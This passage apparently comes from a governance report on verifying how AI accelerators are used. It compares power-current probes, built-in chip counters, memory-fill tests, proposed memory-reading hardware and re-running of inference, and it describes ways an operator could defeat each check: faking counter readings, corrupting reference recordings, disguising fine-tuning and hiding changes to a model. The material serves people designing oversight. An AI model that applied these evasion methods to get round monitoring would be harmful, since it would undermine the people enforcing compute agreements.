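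The objection also does not apply to models that developers keep private. Petrie and colleagues say that flexHEG could govern even widespread use of a frontier model if the weights never left approved devices. One state could then let another run its model privately without letting it copy the model or switch off its safeguards. A gaming card could not replace an approved device because it would never receive the weights. But the guarantee has to hold on every accelerator that runs the model. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and only a few to break rules on fine-tuning.

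## Experiments with signals other than link traffic

An accelerator that sends almost nothing over its links still draws current, gets warm and fills its memory, all of which an inspector could measure directly. In 2026 several researchers tested such measurements on real chips, and the best methods distinguished training from inference on a single accelerator more than 95 percent of the time. But each result depends on who controls the sensor. Reading the chip's memory would reveal more, but most methods for doing so are still proposals.

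### Measuring the supply current

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe is a coil that picks up the current's magnetic field, so it needs no electrical connection to the chip and doesn't rely on the chip's software. The probe took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

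They made 930 of these recordings, 680 of them from 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran ten times in each of four modes: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and fine-tuning that adds up the gradients from several batches before each weight update. The other 250 recordings came from 25 workloads unrelated to AI models, such as sorting numbers or leaving the chip idle.

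A program then reduced each recording to 30 numbers, most of which describe how the fluctuations in the current are spread across frequencies. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, used these numbers to classify first whether the chip was running an AI model and then whether it was training one. In tests using only models absent from its training data, it classified 97 percent of recordings correctly. Always answering "training" would have been correct 55 percent of the time.

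The clearest sign of training is the optimiser update, when the chip changes the weights at the end of each step. The forward and backward passes are mostly large matrix multiplications, which keep the arithmetic units busy. During the update, the chip reads each weight's gradient, its 32-bit copy and Adam's two averages, does about a dozen operations on them, and writes the results back.

With the usual training recipe, the update moves about 28 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for a model with 4 billion parameters. An H100 needs about 33 milliseconds to move that much data to and from its HBM, but the arithmetic takes a millisecond at most. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for nearly the whole update, and the chip draws less current. With 4,096 tokens per batch, this dip in current would recur seven or eight times a second. Inference doesn't produce this dip because it has no update.

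The dip is much shorter with LoRA, which changes far fewer weights. For the 70-billion-parameter example model, the update would move about 6 GB and last about 2 milliseconds in a step of 1.7 seconds. The backward pass also leaves traces in the current, but LoRA on a large model is probably still harder to recognise than full fine-tuning of a small one.

A probe of this kind needn't be expensive. Almost all of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, and the classifier was still right about 95 percent of the time with 38,000 readings a second, slightly below the sampling rate of a music CD.

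The main requirement is that the inspector owns the probe and can stop the operator from tampering with it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require continuous on-site monitoring. If the requirement is met, the operator can't falsify the reading with software and can change the signal only by changing the workload itself.

All of the recordings came from one card, so they don't show whether the method works on other chips. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, the part of inference that most resembles training. This makes the test harder in one way, but it leaves out token generation, which a chip that serves users spends much of its time doing.

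### Learning only the declared work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that, unlike a classifier, needs no examples of the work that an agreement forbids. The operator declares what the chip will do, the inspector records the chip's supply current while it does that work, and a monitor later flags any current that looks different.

Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200, using a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and idling. Kimpson trained an isolation forest on recordings of this work. An isolation forest splits the recordings at random, on one measurement after another, until each is alone. An unusual recording is isolated after only a few splits and so gets a high score. Kimpson used a second set of recordings of declared work to set the threshold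 above which a score counts as suspicious.

The monitor scored a five-second stretch of current every second and raised an alarm if three of five consecutive stretches were suspicious. On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among the declared inference. The recording cut four short. The monitor detected all the other 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

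The monitor also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. It raised none in those 29 minutes, though such a short test can't rule out a rate of about six an hour. For a thousand busy chips, that rate would mean about 6,000 false alarms an hour, far too many to investigate.

The monitor's performance is limited by the quality of its reference, the recordings of declared work that it learns from. Kimpson tested this by removing parts of the reference. When idling was missing from both sets of recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip stood idle. This failure is serious, but an inspector would notice it at once.

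A more dangerous failure occurred when the recordings used to train the forest lacked idling but those used to set the threshold included it. Idling then looked very unusual, which raised the threshold so high that both idling and hidden training fell below it. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms, so everything appeared to be in order.

Training that gets into the reference can cause the same silent failure. The operator controls the chip while the inspector records the reference, so the inspector needs a way to be sure that no training happens then. Kimpson suggests occasionally testing the monitor with known training workloads. The working monitor flagged all of them, and the one that had failed because of idling flagged 0.17 percent. But some corrupted monitors would pass this test, because they still detect obvious training and miss only the training that most resembles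 declared work.

The reference should also cover several days. When Kimpson used a few minutes from a single session as the reference, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the token generation recorded on other days, compared with 11 percent in the rest of that session.

An alarm from this monitor means the chip did something undeclared, which may be neither training nor harmful. When the chip ran ordinary programs unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. The monitor suits an agreement under which the operator declares every job in advance, but it would be hard to use on a research cluster where people try something new every hour.

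Kimpson also tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled all of Kimpson's prompt-reading recordings as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 percent of the time, but completely missed one run of hidden training. Kimpson had used the same type of chip and probe as Gargiulo and Kulp, but a much smaller model. An inspector therefore can't assume that a classifier developed in one laboratory will work on somebody else's jobs.

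### Counters built into the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide: how busy the compute units and the memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the send and receive rates on PCIe. Reading them once a second doesn't slow the chip. Nvidia's profiling tool can read more detailed counters, but Rahman and Tajdari report that doing so makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

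A random forest distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy on nine types of chip, from a laptop card to the B200. When trained on eight types and tested on the ninth, it was right at least 99 percent of the time on undisguised work. The studies of supply current did not test other types of chip, so this is the best evidence that one classifier could work in a data centre with several types of chip.

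The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the 30-second stretches that contained no training. A new stretch starts every 15 seconds, so at that rate each chip would produce about 5,300 false flags a month. These errors would probably cluster in a few unusual workloads, which would make them easier to explain. An inspector would still need a rule for combining many readings into one decision.

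Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use is the hardest sign of training to hide. Training on a text should take about three times as much energy as reading it, because the backward pass adds arithmetic. An inspector would also have to know how much text the chip processed, because reading three times as much text would use about the same energy as training. A link monitor could supply that number. The comparison works only for text that the chip processes in bulk, because writing an answer for one user takes far more energy per token than the arithmetic alone requires.

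The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of training spread over several chips. It did worse on single chips, which have no traffic with other chips to reveal the training. Rahman and Tajdari call the single-chip case much less important, which is reasonable if the aim is to stop frontier training. But the method is therefore weakest on jobs that a link monitor also has trouble with. Disguising fine-tuning lowered some detection rates in their study and in Gargiulo and Kulp's, in the worst cases to below half.

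All these results assume that nobody falsifies the counters. An operator who owns the chip controls the software that reads them, and could report invented values or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore want a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signatures made with a key stored in the hardware, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. These requirements are close to those for flexHEG, so using the counters does not remove the need to build secure hardware.

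The assumption is much safer for rented chips, because the cloud company controls the machine and a customer who only runs programs on it can't easily change the counter readings. The company could start using such a classifier now to monitor its customers.

### How much work a power reading can exclude

Identifying the kind of work is different from measuring its amount, and a power reading alone reveals very little about the amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power reading would fail to rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed. For Nvidia's A100, the worst-case fraction was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because full speed refers to the declared number format, and hidden work could use a faster one.

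If the inspector can impose further restrictions, such as re-running the declared work, the fraction falls to as little as 0.059. That would rule out a large secret training run on a large cluster. On a single A100, however, 0.059 of a month's capacity is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, enough for more than 20 of the LoRA jobs described earlier.

Large training runs are also easier to detect from a distance, because thousands of chips work in step and the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs in simulations of such a building. A job on one chip would change the building's total power draw too little to be noticed.

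### Testing whether the memory is full

Another approach is to check what the operator could be keeping in memory. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that fills the memory with random data and then checks that the data is still there. The test doesn't rely on the chip's counters or firmware, or on the host.

The inspector first sends the chip a large block of random data, 60 GB in the test on an H100. Random data can't be compressed, so it takes up the full 60 GB of HBM. Later, at a time the operator can't predict, the inspector sends a new random number. The chip has to combine this number with the stored data in a hash calculation that needs a lot of memory, and send back the result.

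Each step of the calculation determines which part of the data the chip needs next, so the chip can't prepare the answer before the number arrives, or fetch the right parts of the data early. The inspector checks that the answer is correct and came quickly enough.

If the operator has moved the random data to the host's main memory to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over PCIe, which is about 50 times slower than an H100's HBM. Copying the whole block back first would take almost a second. On the H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory, which is easy to measure. When a 72-billion-parameter model ran on the same chip, the model and the data did not both fit, so part of the data ended up in the host's memory and the answers slowed down visibly.

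This test limits the size of a hidden model, which monitoring link traffic can't do once the model is loaded. But the limit has to be very tight to be useful. An H100 holding 60 GB of random data still has 20 GB free, enough for Nanbeige4.3-33B at 4 bits per parameter. To exclude that model, the inspector would have to fill nearly all of the memory, which would also prevent the chip from doing legitimate work. The test therefore makes most sense for chips that are supposed to be idle, for example during an agreed pause.

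The test also doesn't identify an individual chip. Monfared and colleagues propose using tiny rounding differences to check that the answer came from the right model of chip, but they accept that another chip of the same model could give it. An inspector would need a link monitor or a physical check to rule this out. Monfared and colleagues also did not set a formal time limit for answers or measure how often the test would give a wrong result.

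The same researchers timed several kinds of computational puzzle and found that they took longer when a language model was also running on the chip, so a delay suggests that something else is using the chip. However, running puzzles continuously uses power and slows down legitimate work, while the memory test takes hardly any time between checks.

### Proposals for reading the memory

An inspector who could read HBM would learn what it contains as well as how full it is. Neither of the two main proposals for reading HBM has the kind of experimental evidence that supports the current probes.

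In the first, an interlock or another device plugged into PCIe reads HBM by direct memory access, without involving the host's processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking snapshots at random times and storing only their hashes. In a later audit, the operator would hand over the full snapshots, which must match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how the chip got from one snapshot to the next.

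Such reads would need little bandwidth. The example LoRA job on a 70-billion-parameter model keeps about 3.3 GB of trainable weights, gradients and averages in memory, or about 1.1 percent of a 288 GB package. An inspector who read 260 random blocks would have a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one block of this training state. With 1 MB blocks, the reads would occupy the link for about 4 milliseconds. The inspector would still have to recognise the block as part of an undeclared job.

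The main difficulty is trusting the data. It passes through several components between HBM and the inspector's device, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to replace it on the way. The device has no second view of the memory to check it against, so an operator who managed this could return the contents of an innocent job while the chip ran another.

Petrie and Aarne also consider the small management processors that Nvidia already builds into its chips. These reportedly have access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. Data that stays on the chip is much harder to intercept. But the management processors run Nvidia's proprietary firmware, so a rival state would have to trust Nvidia.

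The second proposal, Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory*, would place a small "guarantee chiplet" with a published design beneath the HBM stacks, inside the package. Everything the compute dies read or write would pass it. The chiplet could take snapshots, record instructions, and repeat a random sample of the computations to check that the chip did what the operator declared.

From this position, training should be easy to tell from inference. During inference, the chip never overwrites the weights and writes little besides the KV cache. Full fine-tuning overwrites every weight at every step, and LoRA keeps overwriting the same few gigabytes. A chiplet that only counted writes to each region of memory could probably distinguish the two without analyzing the kernels. It couldn't store all the traffic, so any closer check would have to use random samples, as Petrie proposes.

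Using the chiplet would not require trusting the compute dies, and its position would make it hard to reach without damaging the package. It could work with accelerators from several makers, because they all use the same memory standard. But nobody can add the chiplet to a finished package, so accelerators already in use could not have it.

The table compares the methods. The last column gives the assumption that an operator would be most likely to attack.

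| Method | Status | Result | What the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probe with a classifier (Gargiulo and Kulp) | tested on one H200 | 97% accuracy | the probe and its attachment |
| Current probe with a record of declared work (Kimpson) | tested on one H200 | 188 of 188 hidden episodes caught | the probe and the reference recordings |
| Built-in counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | tested on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | the counters and the software that reads them |
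| Random data in memory (Monfared and colleagues) | tested, error rates unknown | delay of over 350 milliseconds if the data has moved | that the right chip is answering |
| Direct memory reads (Petrie and Aarne) | proposal | none yet | every component between HBM and the reader |
| Chiplet beneath the memory (Petrie) | proposal | none yet | the chiplet and whoever makes it |

### Telling harmful inference from harmless

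The tested methods can distinguish training from inference or show that the memory is full, but none has been shown to distinguish harmful inference from harmless inference. There is good reason to doubt that they could, because removing a model's refusals changes the values of its weights but not their number, so the chip reads the same amount of memory and does the same amount of arithmetic. Kimpson's monitor would presumably accept the modified model as declared work, although nobody has tested this.

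Physical signals can sometimes reveal text. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports that electromagnetic emissions from a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer, revealed output tokens and some information about the user's prompt when it ran a 1-billion-parameter model. The result may not carry over to a data-centre accelerator, which does far more at once and often answers many users in the same step. If it did, the inspector would in effect be reading every user's conversations. Rahman and Tajdari consider it an advantage of their counters that they do not reveal such content.

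Repeating some of the inference is more promising, and the audit at the edge of a data centre, described earlier, also depends on it. For each record the inspector picks, the operator has to supply the model's weights and the question in readable form. The inspector then runs the model again on trusted hardware and checks that it gives the recorded answer.

The obstacle is that the same calculation often gives slightly different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Accelerators split up long sums in different ways depending on the software and on how many requests they process together. A tiny difference can change which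 word the model picks, and then the rest of the answer diverges.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that inference results are hard to reproduce exactly mostly because the settings used were not recorded. When the chip type, weights, software, division of the model among chips, and number of requests in the batch were the same, ordinary serving software gave bit-identical results. The exceptions were certain kernels for quantised models that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the chip's rounding on an ordinary processor. For one attention block and a 4,000-token text, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values.

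Checking 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens each, with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, takes only about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a little over an hour on one B200.

Inspectors may not need an exact match to catch large changes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares each recorded token with the one a trusted copy of the model would choose using the same random numbers. With only 300 tokens, this method could almost perfectly distinguish a 4-bit quantised model from the original. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes measuring how far an answer deviates from a calculation without rounding errors, since a substituted model should cause a much larger deviation than ordinary noise does. An exact match is still better for catching small changes, such as light fine-tuning that an operator hopes will pass as noise.

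Re-running also helps an inspector check for harm, because it ties readable text to the recorded traffic. Without it, an operator who encrypts questions before they reach the link could show the inspector innocent questions in place of the real ones. Re-running an invented question would almost never produce the recorded answer. Once the inspector has the real text, a person or a filter can judge it.

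That judgement may still be wrong, since a student and someone planning a poisoning can ask the same chemistry question. The inspector also sees private conversations and valuable weights, unless both sides trust some device to make the comparison and report only the result.

Random checks are also poor at finding rare events. One chip that generates 57 tokens a second produces about 246,000 answers of 600 tokens in a month. If ten of them are harmful, a random sample of 3,200 has only about a 12 percent chance of including one. Such checks would almost certainly catch an operator who runs a modified model all month, but they would probably miss a person who needs only a few good answers to a dangerous question.

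Cankaya's results cover only inference on Nvidia chips. Training is harder to repeat exactly because some common software for the backward pass adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers can choose versions that don't. A chip that spends the month fine-tuning and sends nothing out leaves no answers to check, so a current probe is the better tool for that case.
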